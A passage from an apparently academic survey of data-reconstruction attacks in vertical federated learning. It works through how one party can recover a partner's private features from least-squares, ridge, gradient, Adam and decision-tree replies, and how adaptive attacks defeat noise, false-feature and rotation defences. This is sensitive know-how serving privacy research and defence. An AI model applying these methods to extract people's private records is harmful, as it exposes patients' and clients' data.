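for some invertible $p \times p$ matrix $M$, whose entries the replies can't reveal. Anything else she knows about Bob's features restricts these $p^2$ numbers, and with enough such facts she can solve for them. She can also go after one feature at a time. Each column of $X$ is $V$ times one column of $M$, so for a single feature she is missing only $p$ numbers.

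Some useful facts are not secret. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz, 2022) assumes that Alice knows the names, types and ranges of Bob's features, because she needs them to decide whether to work with him.

Knowing only each feature's range usually narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. In the four-person example, Bob's features are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and Alice knows that every column has the form $(s,\; s+t,\; t,\; 0)$. Suppose she also knows that he rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. Then the largest entry, $s+t$, must be 1, and the column must be $(s, 1, 1-s, 0)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. She now knows person 2's exact values and is missing only $s$ for each feature. If Bob had only one feature, the range would be enough, because she could divide his reply by its largest entry. Rassouli and colleagues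 prove a similar result for predictions from logistic regression. If Bob has one feature and Alice knows only the signs of the model's parameters, she can reconstruct the feature perfectly from enough predictions.

### True values for a few people

Alice learns much more from true values. Suppose she knows the cholesterol level of $p$ of her patients. Write $x_K$ for these values, $V_K$ for the same patients' rows of $V$, and $m$ for the missing column of $M$. Then

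$$x_K = V_K m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = V_K^{-1}x_K \quad\text{and}\quad x = Vm .$$

If Bob has ten features, Alice can calculate the cholesterol levels of all 10,000 patients from those of ten, as long as those ten patients' rows of $V$ are linearly independent. If she has the ten patients' complete records, she can do the same for every column and recover Bob's whole table.

In the four-person example, if Alice knows that person 1 has the first feature and person 3 does not, then $s=1$ and $t=0$, so the column is $(1,1,0,0)$. Knowing person 4's value would not have helped her, because it is zero in every column.

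A hospital could easily have ten such values, since patients bring in old test results and the hospital may have run some of the tests itself. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, point out that people also know their own records, so a small group could pool theirs. They study a harder problem, in which the owner of a table publishes a rotated copy with the rows shuffled. The attacker must first match each known person to a published row by comparing lengths and distances, which a rotation preserves. In vertical learning the parties have already matched their records, so Alice can skip this step.

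With fewer than $p$ known patients, she gets exact values only for patients whose rows of $V$ are combinations of the known patients' rows. With more than $p$, she can fit $m$ by least squares, which helps if Bob rounds his replies or adds noise. Giannella and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues proposed using linear regression this way against data that the owner had rotated and then added noise to.

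### Yes/no features

Alice may not need any true values if some of Bob's features are yes/no, coded as 1 and 0. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, turn this into a search for vectors of zeros and ones in the column space. With 10,000 people there are $2^{10{,}000}$ such vectors, far too many to try. But a column's values for $p$ suitable people determine its values for everyone else, so Alice can guess those $p$ values and check each guess:

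1. She picks $p$ people whose rows of $V$ are linearly independent.
2. She goes through all $2^p - 1$ ways of giving these people zeros and ones, leaving out all zeros.
3. For each guess $c$, she computes $m = V_K^{-1}c$ and then $Vm$, the values that the guess implies for everyone.
4. She keeps the vector if all its entries are 0 or 1.

This can't miss a yes/no feature, because the feature's true values for the $p$ people are one of the guesses.

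In the four-person example, Alice picks persons 1 and 3, so her guesses are values for $s$ and $t$.

| Guess for persons 1 and 3 | Implied column | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $(1,1,0,0)$ | Keep |
| 0 and 1 | $(0,1,1,0)$ | Keep |
| 1 and 1 | $(1,2,1,0)$ | Reject, since person 2 has a 2 |

She now has the exact values of both of Bob's features. She still doesn't know what they measure, but she can often guess from how common the ones are in each column. If 15% of her patients smoke and 4% have a rare allergy, a column with 15% ones is more likely to record smoking.

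If Bob fits with an intercept, Alice also can't tell yes from no, because the column of ones is then in the space, and subtracting a yes/no column from it gives another vector of zeros and ones. In the example, five nonzero vectors would remain: the two features, their opposites $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$, and the column of ones. She would know which people have the same value for each feature, and one known value of that feature would tell her which group has it.

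Ye and colleagues tested the search on split neural networks in which Bob's part is a single linear layer. He sends $XW^\top$, where $W$ holds his weights. If the layer has at least as many outputs as he has features and $W$ has full rank, the outputs span the same space as his features, as least-squares replies do. They trained a network on each of five public data sets and applied the search to Bob's outputs for all the records. Bob had between 6 and 15 features, at least one of them yes/no, such as a credit card holder's gender or the financial standing of a family applying to a nursery school. Without added noise, the search recovered every yes/no feature with 100% accuracy.

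On the forest data set, covertype, it also returned some combinations. Bob had 10 features for 581,012 plots of land. Four of them were a *one-hot* code for a category, with one column per possible value and a 1 in the column that applies. Each plot has a 1 in at most one of these columns, so adding any of them together also gives a vector of zeros and ones. Of the 1,023 guesses, 15 survived, one for every non-empty selection of the four columns. Alice can still recover the category, because the four real columns are the ones that aren't sums of others.

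When there are many people, a wrong candidate is unlikely to pass the zero-one test by chance. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (Slawski, Hein and Lutsik, 2014) described the same kind of search earlier, for separating the cell types in blood samples. For a table filled by coin flips, it bounds the probability that some weighted sum of the columns, with weights adding up to one, gives a vector of zeros and ones that is not already a column. This probability shrinks exponentially with the number of people. For ten features and 100 people, the leading term of the bound is about $10^{-10}$.

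### Whether the search is too hard

Ye and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a column space contains a nonzero vector of zeros and ones is NP-hard. A fast method for all cases would therefore give fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from one of these, Exact Cover, which is the problem of deciding whether we can pick from given subsets of $N$ items so that the chosen subsets together contain every item exactly once.

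For any such puzzle, they build a table with one column per subset and one extra column. Alice's task is to weight and add the columns so that every entry of the result is 0 or 1. Call the extra column's weight $t$. The table has three kinds of row:

- For each column there is a row with a 1 in that column and zeros elsewhere. The resulting entry is the column's weight, so every weight must be 0 or 1. A subset with weight 1 counts as picked.
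- For each item there is a row with a 1 for every subset that contains it and $-1$ in the extra column. The resulting entry is the number of picked subsets containing the item, minus $t$.
- The last row has twice the size of each subset, and $-2N$ in the extra column. The resulting entry is twice the total size of the picked subsets, minus $2Nt$.

The last entry is even, so it must be 0. If $t$ were 0, the picked subsets would have total size zero, so all weights would be zero, which the problem rules out. So $t = 1$ and the picked subsets have total size $N$. The second kind of row ensures that every item is in one or two of them. Since these counts add up to $N$, each item is in exactly one, and the picked subsets solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives a vector of zeros and ones.

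This result describes how the difficulty grows with the number of features in the worst case, so it does not guarantee Bob's protection when he contributes only a few, as organisations often do. In the search above, the work grows in proportion to the number of people but roughly doubles with each extra feature. Ye and colleagues timed the search for 10 to 28 features and up to 10,000 people on a rented server with 32 virtual processors, and extrapolated to 30 features. They argue that the time is acceptable unless Bob has very many features, because Alice can save his messages and run the search for weeks or months afterwards.

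She can also save time by dropping a guess as soon as it produces an entry that isn't 0 or 1. Slawski and colleagues find that checking just one more row eliminates a substantial share of the guesses. Their analysis suggests that the total work falls from about $np2^p$ steps to about $p^2 2^p$. The table gives rough times for both with 10,000 people, on a machine that does 100 billion steps a second.

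| Bob's features | Guesses | Checking everyone | Dropping guesses early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 2 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 1 billion | 1 hour | 10 seconds |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 7 weeks | 5 hours |
| 50 | $10^{15}$ | 180 years | 11 months |

Trying every guess therefore becomes impractical somewhere between 40 and 60 features. But Alice can use integer programming software, which rules out large groups of guesses at once. Slawski and colleagues used it on tables with 80 columns, for which there are about $10^{24}$ guesses. In their experiments on random tables without noise, the software always found the true columns and no others. Real features that depend on one another may be harder to recover.

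The difficulty of this search depends on the dimension of the whole column space, not on the number of yes/no features. The search is infeasible against a laboratory with three yes/no features and 100 continuous ones. One-hot coding also increases the dimension, since a category with 40 possible values adds as many as 40 columns. If several organisations sum their outputs before Alice sees them, the dimension is the total for all of them. Features with more than two known values also make the search harder. With six possible values, Alice has $6^p$ guesses instead of $2^p$.

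Bob is also safer if Alice has seen only part of his column space, as in an honest run where she has few features of her own. Her search won't find a yes/no column that lies outside the exposed part. The difficulty of the search doesn't protect him if Alice knows the true values for $p$ people, because she then only has to solve $p$ linear equations.

### Planting a false feature

Bob can try to make the search return something harmless, most obviously by adding random noise. But Ye and colleagues found that enough noise to stop the attack made the models less accurate. They also built a version of the search that tolerates some noise by looking for the vector of zeros and ones closest to the column space.

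Their own defence has two parts. Bob first squeezes his $p$ features into $p-1$ mixtures, which removes one dimension from the space. He then fills the gap with a false feature made of coin flips. For a person with features $x$, he sends

$$z = PQx + ua ,$$

where $Q$ turns the $p$ features into $p-1$ mixtures, $a$ is that person's coin flip, and $P$ and $u$ are weights. The real yes/no columns generally no longer lie in the space that Alice sees, but the coin flips do. In the tests, the search returned only the coin flips, and the models lost almost no accuracy. Training adjusts $Q$ along with the other weights, so the network can give up whichever mixture it needs least.

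An attacker who expects this defence can get around it. Once Alice has found the false feature, she can keep only the people whose coin flip was 0. For them $ua$ is zero, so she sees the undisguised $PQx$ and can search again. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2022 paper and test it in a later journal version (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*). On the bank data, the second search was 94% accurate with one false feature and 90% with two. On the credit data, it was 98% accurate in both cases.

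The proposed remedy is to use about $\log_2 n$ false features, which is 16 for the 41,188 clients in the bank data. There are then more possible patterns of coin flips than clients, so Alice can't find a large group with the same pattern.

| Data set | False features | Model accuracy without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 16 | 90.9% | 89.8% |
| Credit | 15 | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Nursery | 14 | 100.0% | 99.1% |
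| Covertype | 20 | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| COVID | 13 | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Monkeypox | 15 | 70.2% | 67.3% |

The defence has modest drawbacks, but the argument that it is safe covers only an attacker who sorts people by their coin flips. Ye and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against one and two false features, not against this many. Alice could instead keep everyone, set aside the false columns and anything closely resembling them, and look for the next vector of zeros and ones that almost fits the space. With thousands of people, random columns hardly change how close a real feature lies to the space, though each one doubles the number of guesses. For the bank data, where Bob has eight features, she would face about $2^{23}$ guesses, or 8 million, which is not many. She could also recognise the false columns, because coin flips are unrelated to anything in her own records, whereas a feature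 like gender usually is related to something there.

### Covariances and counts

Alice may know how Bob's features vary together, for instance from a published study of similar patients. Let $C$ be their covariance matrix, and suppose that Bob measures each feature from its average, so that $X^\top X = nC$. Alice can choose $V$ so that its columns are perpendicular and have length one, which makes $V^\top V$ the identity matrix. Then

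$$nC = X^\top X = M^\top V^\top V M = M^\top M .$$

This gives her $p(p+1)/2$ equations for $p^2$ unknowns. The solutions are $M = R\,(nC)^{1/2}$, where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. With ten features, this reduces the number of unknowns from 100 to 45.

Covariances are more damaging if the attacker starts with a rotated copy of the data. Giannella and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues that uses principal components, the directions in which data vary most, second most and so on. A rotation turns these directions but does not change how much the data vary along each. The attacker estimates the original directions from a separate sample of similar people and matches them to those in the rotated copy, which reveals the rotation. Alice cannot do this matching with the column space alone, because $V$ varies equally in all directions whatever Bob's data look like. She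 could use the attack if she also knew the person-by-person Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between every two patients' features and determines Bob's data up to a rotation.

With the covariances, though, she may need fewer known patients. Giannella and colleagues show how an attacker who is missing only a rotation can use fewer known records than there are features. The attacker picks a random rotation that fits the known records, uses it to estimate the others, and computes the probability that each estimate is close. On a real data set with 16 features, four known records were enough to estimate another person's record to within 7%, with a probability above 0.8. Alice could apply the method to Bob's data after using $C$ to rescale them. But the rescaled data vary equally in every direction, so she would probably learn less from four records than the attacker did in that experiment.

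If the features are yes/no, the matrix $X^\top X$ can reveal individual records even to someone who doesn't know the column space. Its diagonal entries count the people with each feature, and its other entries count those with each pair of features. Hospitals in horizontally partitioned studies sometimes share this matrix as a summary. Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026), in *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, give the example of a clinic with three patients in a public set of COVID-19 test records. For the features "tested positive", "male" and "drive-through test", the matrix it would share has 1 in the first two diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else. So one patient tested positive, one was male, and nobody used the drive-through. Nobody was both male and positive, so the positive patient was a woman. The three records must be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$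 and $(0,0,0)$, in some order. A quarter of the sites in the data had four patients or fewer.

For larger tables, Hanada and colleagues use integer programming to find records that match the counts. They simulated sites with 2 to 20 people and 3, 5 or 10 features. Without noise, they often recovered the whole table, especially at the smallest sites. But more than one table can match the counts, even with as few as four people and three features. For example, the records $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and the records $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(0,0,0)$ both have two people with each feature and one with each pair of features.

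The counts also don't identify which record belongs to whom, but the column space can. In the four-person example, $X^\top X$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so one person has both features, one has neither, and two have one each. Alice knows from the column space that person 4 has neither and that person 2's values are the sums of person 1's and person 3's, so person 2 must have both.

### Statistical independence

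Alice can learn more than covariances allow if Bob's features are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one feature's value doesn't help predict another's. The standard method, *independent component analysis*, relies on the fact that a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the quantities themselves are. Alice therefore looks for weighted sums of the columns of $V$ that are as far from Gaussian as possible. If at most one of the independent features is Gaussian, she recovers all of them, except for their order, scale and sign.

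In the four-person example, Bob's real columns are independent, since each of the four combinations of yes and no occurs once. Their sum and difference, $(1,2,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$, are also uncorrelated, and after division by $\sqrt2$ they have the same variances as the real columns, so covariances can't distinguish the two tables. But the sum and difference are not independent, because the difference is 1 or $-1$ when the sum is 1, and 0 when the sum is 0 or 2. (Four people are enough to show the principle, but a real analysis would need many more.) Gaussian features would give no such clue, because independent Gaussian features of equal variance remain independent and Gaussian when rotated.

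Real features rarely meet these conditions. Blood tests tend to be correlated, and some are close to Gaussian. According to a review by Giannella and colleagues, Liu and colleagues judged the method problematic for attacking mixed data, both for this reason and because the attacker doesn't learn the order and scale of the features. The same review reports that Guo and Wu avoided both problems by using a sample of known records. They run independent component analysis once on the known records and once on the mixed data, then match the two sets of results. The features need not be independent, and the mixing can be any square matrix, not only a rotation.

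If Alice already has $p$ known patients in the joint table, she can solve for $M$ directly and doesn't need this method. The method should help her if her known records belong to other people from the same population, such as patients in an older study. Giannella and colleagues warn that it is quite inaccurate with very few known records, and that the attacker can't tell which estimates are accurate.

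## How the partner's fitting method changes what leaks

When Bob fits by least squares, Alice cannot tell his table $X$ from $XA$ for any invertible $A$, because both give the same replies. More generally, a *symmetry* of a fitting method is a change to Bob's data that leaves all his replies the same. Alice cannot detect such a change with any query, so she can at best recover his data up to the method's symmetries.

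A method with fewer symmetries gives Bob less protection. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) lists the symmetries of common training methods to explain why some networks learn from fewer examples than others, but the list is just as useful for privacy. Newton's method, started from zero weights, gives the same predictions after any invertible remixing of the columns. Gradient descent gives the same predictions after a rotation. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, does so only when the columns are reordered or their signs are flipped.

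The symmetries tell us what Alice can never learn. How much of the rest she can actually get depends on the method.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Bob minimises $\|q - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Write $K = XX^\top$ for the person-by-person Gram matrix. Bob's fitted values are then

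$$Sq, \qquad \text{where } S = K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

If Bob replaces $X$ by $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection (so that $QQ^\top = I$), then $K$ stays the same and so do his replies. Most other remixings change $K$, and Alice can detect them. To find $K$, she starts from

$$I - S = (K+\lambda I)(K+\lambda I)^{-1} - K(K+\lambda I)^{-1} = \lambda (K+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

and therefore

$$\lambda S(I-S)^{-1} = \lambda K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\cdot\tfrac1\lambda(K+\lambda I) = K .$$

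So if she knows $\lambda$ and $S$, she can compute $K$ and then the distance between any two people in Bob's data, since $\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. These distances are in the units Bob used for fitting, unlike the rescaled distances that least squares reveals.

She doesn't need to query every column of $S$. If she places $p$ queries side by side in a matrix $E$ and the replies in $Y = SE$, and the replies are linearly independent, then

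$$S = Y(E^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top .$$

Ridge therefore takes no more queries than least squares, and an honest run that exposes all of Bob's dimensions is also enough.

Take the four people from before, with Bob's features $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and let $\lambda = 1$. The query $(1,0,0,0)$ returns $(\tfrac38, \tfrac14, -\tfrac18, 0)$, and $(0,0,1,0)$ returns $(-\tfrac18, \tfrac14, \tfrac38, 0)$. From these two replies Alice gets

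$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The distances between persons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1 are all 1, and both diagonals have length $\sqrt2$. The four people therefore form a square with person 4 at the origin, but Alice doesn't know which way the square is turned. Under least squares, she would have known only that the shape was a parallelogram. She now has, in effect, a rotated copy of Bob's table, and several of the attacks that use outside knowledge start from such a copy.

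If she doesn't know $\lambda$, she learns all the distances up to one common factor. If she knows that Bob standardised his features, she can find that factor too, because the diagonal of $K$ then adds up to $np$. She also has to know whether he sums or averages the error over people. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) averages it over $N$ people, so its formula has $N\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$.

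A light penalty makes $K$ hard to recover in practice. Suppose Bob has 10,000 people, $\lambda = 1$, and a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others. His model multiplies the part of a query along that feature by 0.99990. If the feature had 10% more variance, the factor would be 0.99991. If Bob rounded his replies to three or four digits, Alice could not see the difference and would learn little more than the column space. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the factors would be 0.50 and 0.52, which she could easily tell apart. People often choose a heavier penalty to stop a model from memorising its data, but it makes the distances easier to recover.

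### Gradient steps

Gradient descent exposes the same matrix. Suppose Bob's part of a split model is linear, so his outputs are $h = Xw$. Alice sends back $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output, and Bob updates his weights to $w - \eta X^\top g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. His next outputs are

$$h' = X(w - \eta X^\top g) = h - \eta K g .$$

Alice has seen $h$ and $h'$, and she sent $g$. If she also knows the learning rate, she learns $Kg$ for another vector $g$ at each step, and after $p$ linearly independent vectors she knows all of $K$. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for any vectors Alice might send, including made-up ones.

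If Bob has only one feature, Alice can recover it up to sign from a single gradient step. In the split-model example from the beginning, his blood test was $b = (2,0,0,-2)$. He sent $(1,0,0,-1)$, received $g = (-1,0,0,1)$, and took a step of size 0.1, which changed his outputs to $(1.8,0,0,-1.8)$. Alice knows that the change, $(0.8,0,0,-0.8)$, must equal $-0.1\,(b^\top g)\,b$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $g$ gives $-1.6 = -0.1\,(b^\top g)^2$, so $b^\top g$ is 4 or $-4$, and $b$ is $(2,0,0,-2)$ or its negative. If Bob had used least squares, she would have learned the feature only up to an unknown multiple.

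Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, prove a similar result for logistic regression trained on small batches. Alice first recovers the ratios between people's values. She then uses the change in one person's score between two visits to their record during training to recover the values themselves, up to sign. She needs only a few passes through the data if the batches are small enough for her to extract individual scores from the summed gradients she receives.

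### What the rotation theorems prove

With two or more features, Alice can no longer do this, according to theorems by Hu and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. Both proofs replace Bob's table $X$ by $XQ$ and his starting weights $w_0$ by $Q^\top w_0$. His first outputs are then

$$XQ\,Q^\top w_0 = Xw_0 ,$$

exactly as before, so Alice sends the same $g$. His updated weights are $Q^\top w_0 - \eta Q^\top X^\top g = Q^\top w_1$, so his next outputs are also unchanged, and the same holds at every later step. Since there are infinitely many rotations, infinitely many tables fit everything Alice sees. Hu and colleagues state this for an Alice who follows the protocol. Ye and colleagues point out that their proof never uses how she computed $g$, so it covers a malicious Alice as well.

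The theorems depend on three premises:

- *At least two features.* With one feature, the only possible $Q$ are 1 and $-1$, so Bob can hide only the sign.
- *Unknown starting weights.* If Bob's layer has as many outputs as features and Alice knows the starting matrix $W_0$, perhaps because both sides used the same random seed, she can compute $X = HW_0^{-1}$ from his first outputs $H$ whenever $W_0$ is invertible. Weights that start at zero are an exception, since rotating zero gives zero. Alice then knows the start and the argument still works.
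- *No outside knowledge.* A rotated table of yes/no features usually contains numbers other than 0 and 1, so an Alice who knows the features are yes/no can rule it out.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Alice cannot reconstruct Bob's input is slightly too strong. A row of zeros stays zero under every rotation, so she still learns person 4's exact values. (Hu and colleagues assume that the data come from a continuous distribution, which excludes such rows.) More importantly, the theorems do not protect any of $K$, which Alice can use to find each patient's nearest neighbours, sort patients into clusters, and pick out those with unusually large values. *VAFL*, the direct-solution method mentioned earlier, cites ambiguity up to rotation as one of its protections, and the same caution applies to any quantity it releases that lets a partner compute $K$.

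Semenov and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity stops actual attacks. In the UnSplit attack, the attacker trains a copy of Bob's network and adjusts guessed images until the copy's outputs match his. When Bob's part was a fully connected network, the attack matched his outputs for handwritten digits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of $3\times10^{-8}$, but did not recover the images. When his part was a convolutional network, the attack recovered them quite well. They explain that a convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, and no set of such filters can undo a rotation of all the pixels, so the network lacks the symmetry. The other attack they tested, which uses a public set of similar images, also failed against the fully connected network. Neither attack tried to compute $K$ and match it against known records, so the results provide little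 evidence about an attacker who does.

### Adam

Semenov and colleagues show that, as the list by Li and colleagues implies, the theorem by Ye and colleagues does not extend to Adam, although Ye and colleagues write that it does. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient, which it gets by squaring the gradient entry by entry. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this matters because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. In models built as a product of two matrices, Singh finds that Adam separates rotated copies starting at the first step.

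The four-person example shows how much this can expose. On its first step, Adam moves every weight up or down by the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Suppose Bob's layer has two outputs and a learning rate of 0.1, and Alice sends $(-1,-1,-1,0)$ for one output and $(-1,0,1,0)$ for the other.

1. For the first output, both of Bob's weights rise by 0.1, so the output changes by $0.1\times(1,2,1,0)$, the sum of his features.
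2. For the second output, one weight rises and the other falls, so the output changes by $0.1\times(1,0,-1,0)$, their difference.
3. Alice divides by 0.1. Half the sum of the two vectors is $(1,1,0,0)$, and half their difference is $(0,1,1,0)$.

She has Bob's real columns, up to order and sign, without needing to know that they were yes/no. With more features, she would have to search for the right pattern of pluses and minuses. That search quickly gets harder as features are added, but no symmetry makes it impossible.

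Bob can restore the protection by rotating his table with a secret random rotation before he trains. Whatever method he uses, Alice can then recover at most the rotated table, which depends on his data only through $K$. For gradient descent, Semenov and colleagues prove that the protection holds even if Alice knows the starting weights and sends made-up derivatives. The rotation may change the result when Bob trains with Adam. They give an example in which Adam finds the best solution without the rotation but gets stuck at a worse one after a rotation by 45 degrees. They also prove that Adam still converges after rotation for a class of well-behaved loss functions.

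Bob can also hide the distances by whitening his features first, which means replacing them with uncorrelated linear combinations of equal variance. Then $K = nH$, where $H$ is the hat matrix, and ridge regression returns $\frac{n}{n+\lambda}Hq$. Alice learns only the column space, as with least squares. But people usually choose ridge because it shrinks the weak, unreliable directions most, and after whitening it shrinks every direction equally.

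In general, a method that doesn't distinguish between columns also can't use information about which column is which. Li and colleagues construct a task with $d$ inputs where any rotation-blind method needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, while a convolutional network needs a fixed number regardless of $d$.

### Decision trees

A decision tree divides people by cut-offs, such as cholesterol above or below some value, and predicts the average label in each group. If Bob replaced cholesterol by its logarithm or its square, the tree could still form the same groups and give the same fitted values. The fitted values therefore reveal information about the order of a feature's values, but not their scale.

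In *Imitation Privacy*, Xian and colleagues give an example with six people. Bob has one feature, with values 7, 1, 10, 5, 18 and 9 for persons 1 to 6, and he fits a tree with a single cut. Alice sends six queries, each with a 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. If the cut puts that person in a group of $m$ people, the squared error is $1 - 1/m$, so the best cut makes this group as small as possible. Everyone in the group gets the fitted value $1/m$, so Alice can see who belongs to it.

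| Person with the 1 | Group that Alice sees | Fitted value in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 1/3 |

Persons 2 and 5 end up alone, so they are at the two ends. (Xian and colleagues print all zeros for these two replies, but a cut that minimises squared error would return the queries unchanged. Alice could identify the ends from either reply.) Person 4 shares a group with person 2 only, so 4 comes next to 2, and person 1 follows. From the other end, the order is 5, 3, 6. The full order is 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, but Alice can't tell whether it is ascending or descending. She also can't tell whether Bob's values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 or other numbers in the same order. If she knows two people's true values, she has bounds for everyone between them.

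To learn a complete order, Alice needs a cut between every two neighbours. With 10,000 people and one cut per reply, this takes at least 9,999 queries. If Bob's tree has 16 groups, each reply gives her 15 cuts, and the minimum drops to 667. With several features, it is less clear how much Alice learns, although Xian and colleagues call the extension to complex data straightforward. The tree cuts on whichever feature isolates the person best, and Alice can't tell from the reply which feature that was. Someone in the middle of the range for cholesterol may be at the extreme for age, and the probe would then reveal nothing about their cholesterol.

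The scale may stay hidden only in predictions for people in the training data. Many programs place the cut-off halfway between the two nearest training values, and Galili and Meilijson (2016) point out in *Splitting matters* that predictions for new cases then depend on the scale. Between training values of 2 and 10, the midpoint is 6. If Bob squares the feature, the midpoint is 52, or about 7.2 on the original scale, so a new patient with a value of 7 changes groups. Other programs, including xgboost according to their survey, avoid this by cutting at one of the observed values.

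### Models that fit every query exactly

Some models are flexible enough to reproduce any labels they are given. For example, a nearest-neighbour model predicts the label of the most similar person in its training data, and for someone already in that data, the most similar person is themselves. With such a model, Bob would return every query unchanged for almost any table of features, so his fitted values reveal nothing about his table unless some people in it have identical features. A fully grown decision tree, which otherwise gives each person their own group, averages the labels of people with identical features, so Alice can see who they are.

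Kernel regression shows how easily this protection can be lost. It is ridge regression with the inner products in $K$ replaced by another measure of similarity, such as one that falls off with distance along a bell curve. If there is no penalty and no two people are alike, the usual kernels give $S = KK^{-1} = I$, so Bob returns every query unchanged. With any positive penalty, $K = \lambda S(I-S)^{-1}$ holds again, and sufficiently precise replies reveal all the similarities.

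Honest training is also difficult when Bob returns every query unchanged. Alice's remaining error falls to zero after one round whether or not his features are useful, so she has to test his model on patients she left out of the query. His predictions for those patients do depend on his features, and with a nearest-neighbour model, one honest query is enough to leak information about those features. Residuals seldom repeat, so when Bob's prediction for a left-out patient equals the residual of patient 812, Alice knows that patient 812 is the left-out patient's closest match in Bob's records.

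Barzilai and colleagues show that predictions on new cases can reveal the training records themselves. They reconstructed recognisable faces from a kernel model trained on 500 photographs of celebrities, using only its outputs. They also prove that for many kernels, slightly more than $n(d+2)$ predictions at random new points determine all $n$ training records with $d$ features each. Their attacker knows the full input for every new case, but Alice doesn't know Bob's features for her new patients.

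### Whether Bob can refuse suspicious queries

If Bob's method is linear, it hardly helps him to refuse queries that look like probes, such as a 1 for one patient and 0 for the rest. Alice can send an ordinary residual $r$, later send $r$ with 1 added for one patient, and subtract the first reply from the second to get the reply to the probe. She may not even need probes, since any $p$ independent queries are enough.

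Bob could also test whether each query follows from his last message, but a probe can pass this test. In Assisted Learning, he can find Alice's fitted values by subtracting the residual she sends from the one he sent her. If she uses least squares, the fitted values are perpendicular to the residual she sends. But after Bob sends $(0,-1,1,0)$, Alice can answer with $(0,-1,0,0)$, which is aimed at patient 2 alone. The implied fitted values are $(0,0,1,0)$, which are perpendicular to her query. Assisted Learning also allows Alice to use any method, and with many of them an honest query would fail the test.

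Semenov and colleagues describe SplitGuard, a check for split networks in which the client occasionally submits batches with false labels and examines whether the returned gradients react as they would in real training. The SplitSpy attack evades this check by guessing which records have false labels and leaving them out. Bob could not use SplitGuard here, because Alice holds the labels.

Strict screening would also reject honest partners. Suppose the hospital wants to predict a complication that affected 3 of its 10,000 patients. In Gradient Assisted Learning with squared error, its first query is 0.9997 for those three and $-0.0003$ for everyone else. A rule against spiky queries would block this query and most other work on rare diseases.

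A limit on the number of queries is harder to evade. But like a cap on training rounds, it has to be very low to hide much, and an honest Alice may lose accuracy as a result. Bob also has to count queries across all of Alice's projects, because even an honest second project gives her more replies from the same matrix if he uses the same features, patients and settings.

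## What gradients reveal, and when gradient inversion applies

Some systems for vertical learning don't give Alice a separate number for each person. They give her only the gradient for her own part of the model, summed over a batch of people. For a linear model, this gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_i g_i x_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial F_i},$$

where $x_i$ holds Alice's features for person $i$, and $g_i$ is that person's *weight* in the sum. With squared error, $g_i = -r_i$, the residual with its sign reversed. Alice knows every $x_i$. She doesn't know the weights, which depend on Bob's data, and Bob relies on the sum to hide them.

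### Splitting the sum

Suppose a batch has two patients, whose features at Alice's are $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, and she receives the gradient $(-4, -0.5)$. This gives her two equations:

$$g_1 + 3g_2 = -4, \qquad 2g_1 + g_2 = -0.5 .$$

The only solution is $g_1 = 0.5$ and $g_2 = -1.5$, so the sum lets her recover both residuals, which are $-0.5$ and $1.5$ for squared error.

With a third patient in the batch, Alice has three unknowns and still only two equations. If that patient's features are $(2,-1)$ and the gradient is the same, the weights could be $(0.5+c,\; -1.5-c,\; c)$ for any number $c$. She can't determine any single weight, but she does learn that the first two add up to $-1$. If she finds out one of the three weights some other way, she can compute the other two.

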